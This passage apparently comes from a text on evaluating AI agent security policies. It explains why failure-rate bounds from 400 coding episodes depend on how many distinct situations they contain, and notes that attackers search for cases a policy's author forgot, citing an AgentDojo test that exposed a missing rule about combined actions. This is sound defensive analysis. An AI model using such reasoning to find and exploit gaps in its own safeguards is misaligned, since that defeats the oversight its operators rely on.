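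The bound for the 400 coding episodes depends on how many different situations they contain. If they were 40 situations, each repeated ten times with identical outcomes, the bound would rise from 0.75% to about 7%.

All of these bounds also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An attacker looks for a case the policy's author forgot, and can reuse it once it works. The test in *Bounded Agents* exposed the missing rule about combined actions only because AgentDojo happened to contain four cases that needed it. Without those cases, the measured failure rate would have been lower, but the policy would still have lacked the rule.
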